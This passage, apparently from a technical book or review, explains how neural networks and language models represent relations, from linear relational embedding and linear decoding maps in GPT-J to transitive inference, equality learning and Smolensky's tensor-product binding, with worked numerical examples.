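For each triple (a, R, b), R times a should land on b. Training could simply minimise the squared distance between the two, but that goal has a useless perfect solution. If every vector and matrix is zero, R times a always equals b. Paccanaro and Hinton instead treat R·a as a noisy sighting of one of the known items, and maximise the probability that the item is b:

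P(b | R·a) = exp(−‖R·a − b‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖R·a − vᵢ‖²)

The double bars stand for length, so each exponent contains a squared distance. The sum runs over all the items vᵢ. If R·a is 1 away from b and 2 away from the only other item, the probability is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.018), or about 0.95. It rises if R·a moves closer to b or further from the other item. The full objective is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all training triples. The program adjusts all the vectors and matrices together to increase it, usually for a few hundred rounds.

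### Numbers on a circle

Paccanaro and Hinton first tried the method on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 9, where counting wraps around so that 9 + 3 = 2. The relations were adding or subtracting any number up to 4. In an obvious two-dimensional solution, the numbers are arranged around a circle like the hours on a clock, 36 degrees apart, and "+3" is a matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees.

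After training on 70 of the 90 possible triples, the method completed all 90. It also arranged the numbers in a circle, but in a different order, with neighbours differing by 3. The matrix for +1 rotates by −108.02 degrees. Applying it twice rotates by −216.04 degrees, which is equivalent to 143.96, and the matrix for +2 rotates by 144.02. The learned matrices therefore combine almost exactly as the operations do, though each training triple involved only one operation.

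In the first version, without the wrap-around, the numbers 1 to 50 settled on a spiral. The results for 48 + 4, 49 + 3 and 50 + 2 landed at almost the same point, just beyond the end of the spiral, although 52 was not among the items. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton describe a later version that gradually weakens the push away from other items until an exact match becomes the goal. This version completed all 430 valid triples after training on 143 of them.

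### The family trees again

For the two families, three numbers per person were enough. The method completed all 112 triples with 12 held out of training, even when those 12 included both triples about Colin's aunts. The later version usually completed them all with 28 held out. Paccanaro and Hinton write that Hinton's earlier network typically made one or two errors with only four triples held out. That description is slightly harsher than the 1986 results warrant, but the new method clearly needed fewer training triples.

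Linearity may not be the main reason for the improvement. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts from Relational Data*, Paccanaro describes a non-linear version with a layer of hidden units. He considers it equivalent to Hinton's architecture except in how it treats the people. After training on 100 of the 112 triples, it completed all 112. He credits the improvement to learning vectors for the answers as well as for the questions. Linear relational embedding also uses the same vector for a person in both questions and answers, whereas Hinton's network had two separate codes.

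This also helps with Marcus's objection about Moon, whom Hinton's network would have learned only as an answer. Paccanaro trained the method on his own family tree, with 49 people and 644 triples, but left out the 14 triples that mention his father, Pietro. He then added one fact, that Alberto's father is Pietro, and continued training for 80 rounds. The method then completed all 644 triples, including those with questions about Pietro, who had appeared in training only as an answer. It still needed extra training to learn how to represent him, whereas a logical rule for "father" would apply to a new family at once.

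On the larger tree, most of the method's errors on held-out facts came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother. To exclude him, the method would have to check that the answer differs from the person in the question. Paccanaro and Hinton attributed this to the lack of an explicit mechanism for binding variables.

Paccanaro reports a proof that vectors and matrices can represent any collection of two-place relations, given enough dimensions. For relations with one answer, each person can have a separate axis, and each column of the matrix can store that person's answer. Such a matrix is a lookup table, so it would not help with a missing fact. The good results depended on representing each of the 24 people with only three numbers, much as Hinton's depended on bottlenecks of six units. Relations with two inputs are harder because a linear map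 adds up what each input contributes. It cannot represent "exactly one of the two is true", where the effect of one input depends on the other.

### Looking for linear maps in a language model

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, in which each of many layers computes a new vector for every token in the text. Some relations in these models are nearly linear, which is surprising because nobody trains the models to make them so.

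Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", which the model GPT-J continues with "trumpet". They took the hidden code s at the last token of "Miles Davis", usually from an early or middle layer, and the code o in the last layer, from which the model reads off its answer. The many layers in between are non-linear. To approximate them, the researchers calculated how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. These rates form a matrix. They averaged it over eight subjects to get W, and calculated a constant vector b in the same way:

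o ≈ βWs + b

The factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for W underestimating the size of the changes. The formula must use the same matrix W and offset b for every subject of the relation.

They tested 47 relations with over 10,000 facts, using only facts that the model got right. They measured a map's faithfulness by how often its first choice of token matched the model's. For 48% of the relations, the maps matched the model on more than 60% of subjects. An offset alone did worse, so the matrix was necessary.

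| Relation | Different answers | Map matches model | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| person to occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The last column reports a causal intervention. Hernandez and colleagues used the map in reverse to calculate how to change the code for Miles Davis so that the answer would become "guitar", then put the changed code back into the model. On average across relations, the new answer became the model's top prediction in about 81% of edits. So the model uses the part of the code that the map picks out. But this measure doesn't show whether the model's other predictions about Miles Davis stayed the same, which is a more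 demanding test.

A linear map worked well for "father" in the family trees, but "father" is close to the worst relation for linear maps in language models. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that relations whose answers are names of people or companies have too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly.

### Why some relations fail

The earlier method may miss linear maps that exist. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict what a model would answer about a sentence from the code of the sentence alone. For the tense of a sentence, their probe scored 0.95 out of 1 in matching Gemma 2's answers, while an adapted version of the earlier method scored 0.48. Low scores from the earlier method are therefore weak evidence that a relation is non-linear. But these questions had only 2 to 20 possible answers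 and the probe had thousands of training examples, so we can infer little from this result about relations with many more possible answers, such as that between a person and their father.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same gap in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They suggest that the gap depends less on the relation than on what the model associates with the subject. They used the neutral prompt "X is known for" to estimate which words the model was likely to produce about each subject, then checked how high the relation's answer ranked among them. Across 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps, although it used no information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

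This fits the "capital" relation better than the "father" relation. The maps for "father" were 38 percentage points less faithful than the score predicted, and those for "mother" and "chief executive" were also much less faithful than predicted. All three relations have hundreds of answers, nearly one per subject, which supports the earlier suspicion about large answer sets.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because both studies score only the first token of an answer. When OLMo completed where someone studied, that token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match it without encoding which university it was.

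### Do separate relations share one operator?

Paccanaro and Hinton suggested building the matrices for many relations from a smaller set of shared matrices. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tested a similar idea in GPT-J. The separate matrices for the 47 relations contain about 788 million numbers. The researchers trained compact models that generate all 47 matrices from shared components, and versions with fewer than a million numbers reproduced the correct answers better than the separate matrices did.

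To see why, they applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps that give the stereotypical gender of an occupation, of a character trait and of a university degree were nearly interchangeable, each scoring around 65% on the others' subjects. The occupation map scored higher on traits than the trait map did. Maps whose answers are countries formed a similar group.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract properties, such as gender or country, from whatever subject they receive. This changes the interpretation of the 2023 result, because a map that produces "France" from the code for a French landmark may just pick out the country most strongly associated with the landmark, without representing the relation of being located in a country.

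The shared components also rarely helped with new relations. When the researchers held out whole relations from training, the compact model produced good maps only for those almost interchangeable with a training relation. The exception was arithmetic, where the model trained on operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9" and averaged 96% on held-out operations, perhaps because these form an orderly family, like the rotations of the number circle.

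An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Each linear map multiplies the subject's representation by a matrix and adds a constant. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the matrix for "largest city" with the constant for "capital". The combined map produced the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital map, while the constant alone produced none. For these two relations, the matrix seems to supply information about the country, and the constant seems to determine whether the output is its capital or its largest city. Linear relational embedding used the matrix for both purposes.

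### Why "father of father" is harder in a transformer

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how such a division of labour could arise. If the code for each subject is a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes, such as birthplace, occupation and language, then a different linear map can recover each attribute. The network needs only a small non-linear component to select the relevant attribute. The researchers prove that, for N subjects and R relations, the length of the codes needs to grow only in proportion to R times the logarithm of N.

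They trained small one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found this structure. In the most telling test, they froze the trained network and calculated subject codes that would contain new random facts. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so the selecting component had not memorised particular facts. When the codes were too short, about 80% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. In large language models, they showed that probes can read many attributes out of the codes, but did not show that the models select attributes in this way.

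In the family example, R turned one person's vector into another's, so "father of father" was R times R. The maps in language models instead turn a subject's code in an earlier layer into an answer's code in the last layer, so their output is not the kind of vector they take as input.

Ravfogel and colleagues calculate what this requires for questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" A network that must answer at once can store the answers to all possible chains of relations in the subject's code, but with 10 relations there are already 1,000 chains of three steps. It can instead look up each step in turn, but then its layers must be wide enough to hold every fact. If the network writes down the intermediate answer, it needs neither the larger code nor the wider layers, because the wife's name then enters the network as a new subject, with a code that stores who her mother is.

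Real models seem to use more than one method to follow a chain of relations. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that models sometimes compute the intermediate answer and sometimes reach the final answer with no detectable trace of it. The second pattern was most common where a fixed offset links the subject to the final answer, so adding an offset, the simplest kind of operation, may matter more for such chains than for single relations.

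### Two aunts and a false capital

Even a linear map that fits well gives only one result for each input. Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, but multiplying his vector by the "aunt" matrix gives a single point. If training required both aunts to match that point exactly, they would need the same vector, and the "husband" matrix could not then give Arthur for Margaret and Charles for Jennifer. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore don't require an exact match for such relations, so both aunts end up near the point without coinciding. They then use a separate probability model to determine which nearby vectors count as answers, or whether to answer "don't know". Hernandez and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the answer that the language model ranks highest.

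A fixed map also cannot supply a fact that appears only in the current text. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J thousands of prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence again. The model almost always repeated the falsehood, and its top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. But the linear map, applied to the code for the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer as its top prediction in 54% of cases. The map can still recover London from what the model learned in training, even when the model answers Oslo. The link between England and Oslo must therefore reach the output by a route that the map doesn't capture.

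## Order and sameness: small networks that judge pairs they never saw

When a network learns only one relation, researchers can sometimes calculate from its hidden-layer representations which new pairs it will judge correctly. They have done this most fully for order (which of two items ranks higher). Sameness (whether two items are identical) requires representations with almost the opposite properties.

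### Six comparisons among seven items

Transitive inference is the step from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C". In a typical experiment, seven items are ranked from A to G, and the learner trains only on neighbouring pairs, from "A beats B" to "F beats G". The test covers the other 15 pairs. Pairs with A or G are easy, since A always wins in training and G always loses. But B and D each win one of their two training comparisons, so counting wins gives no reason to choose B over D. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) cites evidence of transitive inference in children, primates, rodents and birds.

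One way to compare B with D is to chain the facts that B beats C and C beats D. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) calls this the algebraic strategy and contrasts it with a geometric strategy, which compares the two items' positions on a line in a single step. Chaining takes more steps for distant pairs, so if each step is noisy, it produces more errors on them. Comparing positions produces fewer errors on distant pairs, because a little noise is less likely to reverse their order. People and animals do better on distant pairs, a pattern called the symbolic distance effect.

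### Two scores and a subtraction

A network can arrive at the geometric strategy without a rule about transitivity. Suppose its hidden layer has one group of units for the first item and another for the second, like the role-specific codes in Hinton's family-tree network. This is an additive code, because the output is the sum of two scores, one for each item, and no unit responds to the combination. A positive output means the first item wins.

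Training presents each pair in both orders, with a target of +1 for (A, B) and −1 for (B, A). The smallest weights that meet these targets make an item's score in second position the negative of its score in first position. If u is the score in first position, the output is

f(first, second) = u(first) − u(second)

Training therefore requires u(A) − u(B) = 1, u(B) − u(C) = 1, and so on. Only evenly spaced scores, such as 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, satisfy all six equations. For B against D, the output is 2 − 0 = 2, so the network chooses B. Its choices are transitive because it compares numbers, and if u(B) is greater than u(C) and u(C) is greater than u(D), then u(B) is greater than u(D).

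The distance effect follows too. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output, the network is right about 84% of the time on neighbours and 98% on items two places apart. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) obtained ranks and a subtraction of this kind using only least-squares estimation, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

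A fully conjunctive code has one hidden unit for each pair. If the output weights start at zero, training raises the weight from the A-B unit to 1 but leaves the weight from the B-D unit at zero, because that unit is never active during training. The output for B against D is therefore 0, and the network has learned only a lookup table of the trained comparisons.

### Codes between the two extremes

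Most hidden layers mix the two kinds of code. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, showed that a single number, the conjunctivity factor, determines how a network with a fixed mixture behaves. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, define it by how similar the hidden codes for different pairs are. Similarity here means multiplying two codes unit by unit and adding up the products. Let s be the similarity of a pair's code to itself, o the similarity of two pairs with one item in common in the same position, and d the similarity of two pairs with none. The conjunctivity factor is

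α = 1 − 2(o − d)/(s − d)

In an additive code, two pairs that share one item gain half the similarity they would gain by sharing both, so α is 0. In a conjunctive code they gain none, so o equals d and α is 1. A hidden layer with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, has an α of about 0.15.

The theory assumes that all items are equally dissimilar at the input and that training changes only the output weights. With any α above 0, such a network could fit all the training pairs by memorising them. It also learns ranks because of norm minimisation, which means that training reaches the output weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the training pairs. One weight of 1 or two weights of 0.5 can produce an output of 1, but the sum of squares is 1² = 1 for the single weight and only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the two. Training therefore divides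 each answer between the items' ranks and the memory for that pair, and the ranks carry over to new pairs.

Cheng and Lippl give a formula for the ranks. When there is no extra penalty on large weights, it implies that every item except the first and last has a rank equal to the average of its neighbours' ranks multiplied by (1 − α). With α at 0, each rank is exactly the average of its neighbours, which makes a straight line. A higher α squeezes the middle items together. For seven items, the formula gives these outputs:

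| Pair | α = 0 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C and E | 2 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B and F | 4 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A and G | 6 | 2.40 | 0.73 | 0 |

All the outputs are positive when α is below 1, so even a largely conjunctive code orders every new pair correctly. But when α is 0.5, the output for C and E is so small that a little noise would reverse it. The table also shows why pairs near the ends of the ranking are easier than pairs in the middle, as they are for people and animals. When α is 0.15, a pair from training can be easier than a new pair two places apart, because the network has partly memorized the answer.

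### When training reshapes the hidden layer

In most networks, training also changes the hidden code. A network is in the "rich regime" when these changes are large. Large changes usually improve generalisation, but Lippl and colleagues found that they made transitive inference worse. Training in this regime also keeps the hidden weights small, and the solution with the smallest weights was a local code that lacks transitivity.

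Yet some networks succeed with every layer trained. Kay and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, found that some recurrent networks, which process items one after another, generalised perfectly even when they had to hold an item in memory. The networks reached more than one solution, and people's behaviour in a large experiment was inconsistent with the networks that used an intuitive solution.

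A small transformer in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) was also trained only on neighbouring pairs and scored above chance at every distance. Its final-layer codes varied most along a direction that ordered the pairs by how far the first item ranked above or below the second, with neighbours in the middle and distant pairs at the ends. Unlike the fixed codes above, this network did not do clearly better on the pairs it was trained on. The failure of the rich networks that Lippl and colleagues analysed therefore does not extend to every network with a trained hidden layer.

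### One upset in the ranking

Real rankings have exceptions. Cheng and Lippl took nine items, A to I, and added one pair, F beats D, to the usual neighbouring pairs. Since D beats E and E beats F, these three items form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The network should learn the loop but still infer that A beats C and that B beats H. This is a sensible target for some real rankings, such as that of starting hands in Texas Hold'em poker. When hands are compared by which is more likely to win, some form loops, but the ordinary inferences outside the loops usually hold.

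Ranks alone cannot represent a loop such as D > E > F > D, since no three numbers satisfy it. An additive code gives D, E and F the same rank, so it fails on the loop but orders all pairs outside it correctly. A conjunctive code memorises the loop but does not infer the order of pairs it never saw.

A mixed code does not simply combine these strengths, because its ranks can put some pairs in the wrong order. For α = 0.15 with no penalty on large weights, the formula gives ranks of 1.15, 0.55 and 0.15 for A, B and C, then −0.19, 0 and 0.19 for D, E and F, and −0.15, −0.55 and −1.15 for G, H and I. The ranks rise from D to F, which is the wrong direction for two of the loop's three pairs, so the memory for individual pairs has to correct them.

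Norm minimisation also causes this, because it favours ranks close to zero and so lowers those of A, B and C and raises those of G, H and I. At α = 0.15, C still ranks above G. At α = 0.4, C falls just below G, and the network's output wrongly favours G over C. Without the exception, a network whose code has α below 1 never makes this kind of error.

Designers often penalise large weights during training because this tends to help with new examples of the same kind. Here, the theory predicts that the penalty makes the error on C and G more likely. Cheng and Lippl tested this on small language models from the Llama and Qwen families, further trained on invented rankings of sports teams and on poker hands. When they changed only the output weights and increased the penalty, accuracy on C against G eventually fell below chance, while accuracy on A against C never did. The theory also correctly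 predicted that adding items outside the loop would do more harm than lengthening the loop. For LoRA, a popular training method that limits how the weights can change, the theory predicted the broad pattern of results but not the effect of changing that limit.

### Why sameness needs a different code

The additive code that works well for order cannot represent sameness. Suppose the output is u(first) + v(second), and should be positive for identical items and negative for different ones. The outputs for (A, A) and (B, B) add up to u(A) + v(A) + u(B) + v(B). The outputs for (A, B) and (B, A) add up to the same total, which cannot be both positive and negative. The code therefore has to depend on the combination of items, but a code with one unit per pair would again be useless for new items.

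Marcus argued that ordinary networks could not learn a general rule of identity. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agree that this is true when each item has its own input unit, because training doesn't change the weights from a new item's unit, as happened with Moon. They attribute the failure to this input code. If each item is instead represented by a random vector, every input unit is active for every item, so training adjusts all the weights that a new item will use.

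They also built a network by hand that detects sameness. For items a and b with two numbers each, its four hidden units compute a₁ − b₁, b₁ − a₁, a₂ − b₂ and b₂ − a₂, and replace negative results with zero. The units' outputs add up to |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is zero only if the items are identical. For (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.1), the sum is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so the items are different. This works even for items the network has never received as input. Like the network for order, it works by subtraction, but it uses the size of the differences and ignores their sign.

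Training can find a solution that works about as well. Networks with 100 hidden units learned from pairs of random ten-number vectors and were tested only on new vectors. They beat chance almost at once and were nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 training examples.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found that networks whose hidden layers changed substantially during training (the "rich regime") learned sameness as a concept. Networks whose hidden layers barely changed were sensitive to irrelevant details and needed exhaustive training. Lippl and colleagues found the reverse for order, so neither way of training is best for all relations.

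### Comparing two comparisons

A harder task, called hierarchical equality, is to judge whether two pairs have the same relation between their items. The answer is yes for AA and BB, because the items in each pair are the same, and yes for AB and CD, because the items in each pair are different. It is no for AB and CC, because only CC has matching items. The psychologist David Premack suggested in 1983 that this task might require a kind of abstraction that only language makes possible.

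Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues trained networks on it without any language. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples, and a network with two needed more than 20,000. People learn comparable rules from dozens or hundreds of examples.

The researchers then reused a network that had learned only the simple task. They applied it to each of the two pairs, then to the two resulting hidden codes as if those were items. It performed above chance with no training on the harder task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. This is good evidence that one learned relation can serve as a component of another, but no evidence that a network would discover the arrangement, because the researchers connected the components themselves.

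### Finding "same" by turning the axes

A network that learns the task from scratch might first work out whether each pair is the same and then compare the two results, or it might do something quite different. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with a causal intervention in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They ran a network on one input, such as AABB, and on another, such as CDEE. They then copied the part of the hidden code thought to record whether the first pair is the same from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network now treats the first pair as different, and its answer changes from yes to no. They scored each hypothesis by how often the network's output matched the prediction, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

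When they searched for groups of hidden units that held the two variables, the best score was only 60%. But a variable need not line up with individual units. Their simplest example is a network that answers yes only if both its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its hidden units mix the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the hidden code is (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer is no. For (1, 1), the code is (0.60, 1.28) and the answer is yes. Replacing h₁ in the first code with 0.60 raises the total to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays no. If h₁ stood for the first input, the answer should have changed to yes.

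These equations rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden code back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is x₁ and the second is x₂. Changing the first coordinate from 0 to 1 and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network's answer becomes yes, as predicted. The network represented the two inputs separately, but along directions that each combined both hidden units.

The researchers kept the larger network's weights fixed and trained a rotation to make the interventions succeed as often as possible. In the first hidden layer, scores rose to between 88% and 100%, depending on the sizes of the layer and the copied part. Scores in the third layer stayed near 50%, perhaps because the network had already combined the two results into an answer.

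A search over rotations might find a pattern in anything, so the researchers also applied it to networks with random weights. It failed when the hidden layer was small, like those in the trained networks, and succeeded only when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. They also checked whether the part that recorded "same" was only a record of which items were present. Attempts to extract the first item's identity from it scored about 50%.

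This check gave a different result for a language model. The researchers trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using a rotation, they found a part of the model's internal representation that seemed to record whether the first word implies the second, with a score of 100%. But they could split that part almost perfectly into representations of the two words' identities, so the model was storing both words there and did not yet represent the relation between them separately.

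By the definition used earlier, the "same" variables are explicit in the rotated code and implicit in the original units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask how much recoding to allow before such a finding becomes trivial. They imagine a circuit that stores only whether the first pair is the same and what the final answer is. We can always recover whether the second pair is the same, because it is the same exactly when the two stored values agree. A flexible enough recoding would therefore "find" a variable that the circuit never computed separately. A rotation cannot do this, because it only computes weighted sums of activities. But allowing only linear recodings can miss real structure, and the paper cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form.

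### One relation and a fixed number of items

In both tasks, the geometry of the code determines which new pairs the network judges correctly. Judging order correctly depends on how much the codes overlap for pairs that share an item. For sameness, new items must lie in directions that training has already covered, and the hidden layer must preserve the difference between the two items.

Each network judges only one relation, so its input never has to specify which. Anna may be taller than Ben but younger, and a single score per person cannot represent both facts. To judge both height and age, a network would need two scores per person and a way to choose between them. The hierarchical task does include a relation between relations, but always at the same depth. A network with input units for four items cannot take eight, so it cannot judge whether two such comparisons are themselves alike.

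## Tensor products: binding items to roles by multiplication

The networks for order and sameness each detect one relation, and separate input units keep their items apart. A code for a sentence must also record who did what to whom, and it must work as part of the code for a longer sentence. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gave a method for building such codes. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. Because the codes come from a formula rather than from training, Smolensky could prove when their parts stay distinct and when they get mixed up.

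### Cats times subject

The recipe starts by breaking a structure into pairs of fillers and roles. Without its verb, "cats chase dogs" has two pairs, cats as subject and dogs as object. Each filler has a vector, and so does each role:

cats = (1, 2)  
dogs = (3, 1)  
subject = (0.6, 0.8)  
object = (0.8, −0.6)

To bind cats to the subject role, we multiply each number in the cats vector by each number in the subject vector. The four products form a matrix with one row for each filler number and one column for each role number. This matrix is the tensor product of the two vectors, written cats ⊗ subject. The code for a whole structure is the sum of the tensor products for all its pairs of filler f and role r:

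code = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (2.4, −1.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| "cats chase dogs" (sum of the two) | (3, −1) | (2, 1) |
| "dogs chase cats" | (2.6, 1.8) | (2.2, −0.4) |

Adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences, but their tensor product codes differ.

Recovering a filler from the code is called unbinding. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply the matrix by the subject vector. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying by the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

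This works because multiplying the subject vector by itself, number by number, and adding the products gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which leaves cats at full strength. Doing the same with the subject and object vectors gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which removes dogs.

No single entry of the matrix stands for cats. The 3 in the top left corner is 0.6 from cats plus 2.4 from dogs, and the other three entries also combine the two. The structure is implicit in the sense used earlier, as the formula was in the number 1944.

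In a network, each entry would be the activity of one binding unit, which multiplies the activity of one filler unit by that of one role unit. Ordinary units only add up weighted inputs, so building the code requires special units that multiply. Reading the code is easier because ordinary units can do it. A unit with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 from the first row computes the first number in the subject's vector, and the same weights work whether the subject is cats, dogs or otters.

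### Familiar codes with simple role vectors

If we change the role vectors to subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), "cats chase dogs" becomes the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The first column is the vector for cats and the second is the vector for dogs. Hinton and colleagues used this code, with separate modules for agent and patient. If each filler also has a single active unit, every binding unit stands for one word in one position, which gives the conjunctive code that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist codes for structured data were special cases of the tensor product.

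When each role is spread over several units, roles can resemble one another. Smolensky (1988), in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, points out that with separate modules, similar items have similar codes only when they occupy exactly the same role. With distributed roles, learning can also carry over between similar roles.

If we measure similarity as before, by multiplying unit by unit and adding up, the similarity of two bound pairs is the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles. The subject and object vectors above have a similarity of 0, so cats-as-subject and cats-as-object don't overlap at all. If the roles had a similarity of 0.5, the similarity of the two pairs would be half the similarity of the cats vector with itself.

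### When the fillers come back intact

Role vectors that overlap make unbinding harder. Suppose subject is (1, 0) and object is (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.6. "Cats chase dogs" is then the matrix with rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the subject vector gives (2.8, 2.6), which is cats plus 0.6 times dogs. Smolensky calls this leakage "intrusion".

Multiplying the same matrix by a different vector, (1, −0.75), removes it and gives exactly (1, 2). This unbinding vector has a similarity of 1 with subject and 0 with object. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proves that unbinding then recovers every filler exactly, provided each role has only one filler.

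Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so the example leaves out the verb. A third role vector would have to be a mixture of the first two, such as subject + object = (1.4, 0.2). Putting "chase" in that role would add a copy of "chase" to both the subject and the object, and no unbinding vector could separate the words again.

A system can also have many more possible roles than numbers per role if it accepts some intrusion. Smolensky calculates that when the role vectors are random and of length 1, with N numbers per role, the average size of the intrusion from one role into another shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The formula gives about 8% for 100 numbers, so about 13 pairs would fit into one code before the intrusions added up to the size of the correct filler. This estimate is cautious because it ignores that positive and negative errors partly cancel. Accuracy declines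 gradually as pairs are added, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation. Separate modules, by contrast, hold everything perfectly until the last one is full, and then have no room for anything else.

We can also unbind in the other direction to find which role a filler occupies. Multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by a suitable vector for cats returns (0.6, 0.8), the subject role. For "cats chase cats", the same operation would return the sum of both roles.

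### Two sentences in one matrix

Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally is still a problem for tensor products. If we add the code for "cats chase dogs" to the code for "otters chase fish", the sum contains cats and otters as subjects and dogs and fish as objects. Adding "cats chase fish" to "otters chase dogs" gives the same matrix. Making the vectors linearly independent doesn't help, because both sums contain the same four products.

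Choosing different roles solves this problem. Smolensky discusses pairs of letters, where the sum of ab and cd equals the sum of ad and cb if the roles are "first" and "second". If the role of a is instead "comes before b", the sum of ab and cd records that a comes before b and c before d, so it differs from the sum of ad and cb. The same can work for sentences if the role of cats is "chaser of dogs". Such a role has parts of its own, so its vector can also be a tensor product. The bound code is then a three-way product, in which each unit multiplies a feature of the chaser, a feature of the chased and a feature of the relation.

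The choice of roles also affects what later layers can compute. With the roles "first" and "second", the codes for the strings aa and bb add up to the same matrix as the codes for ab and ba. The same problem kept additive codes from representing sameness, so a network that reads such a code needs another non-linear layer to tell whether two fillers are identical.

### Sentences inside sentences

A sentence can fill a role. In "Ann knows that cats chase dogs", the object of "knows" is "cats chase dogs". If M is the matrix for that sentence, binding it to the object role gives M ⊗ object, a block of eight numbers. Unbinding the object role returns M, and unbinding the subject role from M returns cats.

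However, Ann ⊗ subject has only four numbers, so we cannot simply add it to a block of eight. The representation also grows quickly with the depth of nesting. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, a sentence inside it takes 10,000, and a sentence three levels down takes a million.

Smolensky avoids the mismatch in size by describing a structure as a binary tree. Each position in the tree, such as "left branch of the right branch", has its own role vector, and only single items count as fillers. All trees then use the same set of units. Exact unbinding still needs independent role vectors for all the positions, and the number of positions can double at each level.

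In return, operations on whole trees become simple. A fixed linear map can extract a tree's left branch by turning each role inside that branch into the corresponding role in the smaller tree and removing the rest. Joining two trees into a larger one is also linear, and none of these maps depends on which items the trees contain.

### Plate's codes of constant size

To keep the code the same size, *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) binds two vectors of n numbers into another vector of n numbers. The result can therefore serve as a filler in a larger structure without adjustment.

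The binding operation is circular convolution. It starts from the same grid of products as the tensor product, then adds up the entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges. For vectors c and x with three numbers each, the three results are:

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂  
t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂  
t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

Binding (1, 2, 3) to (4, 0, 1) therefore gives (6, 11, 13). Nine products have become three numbers.

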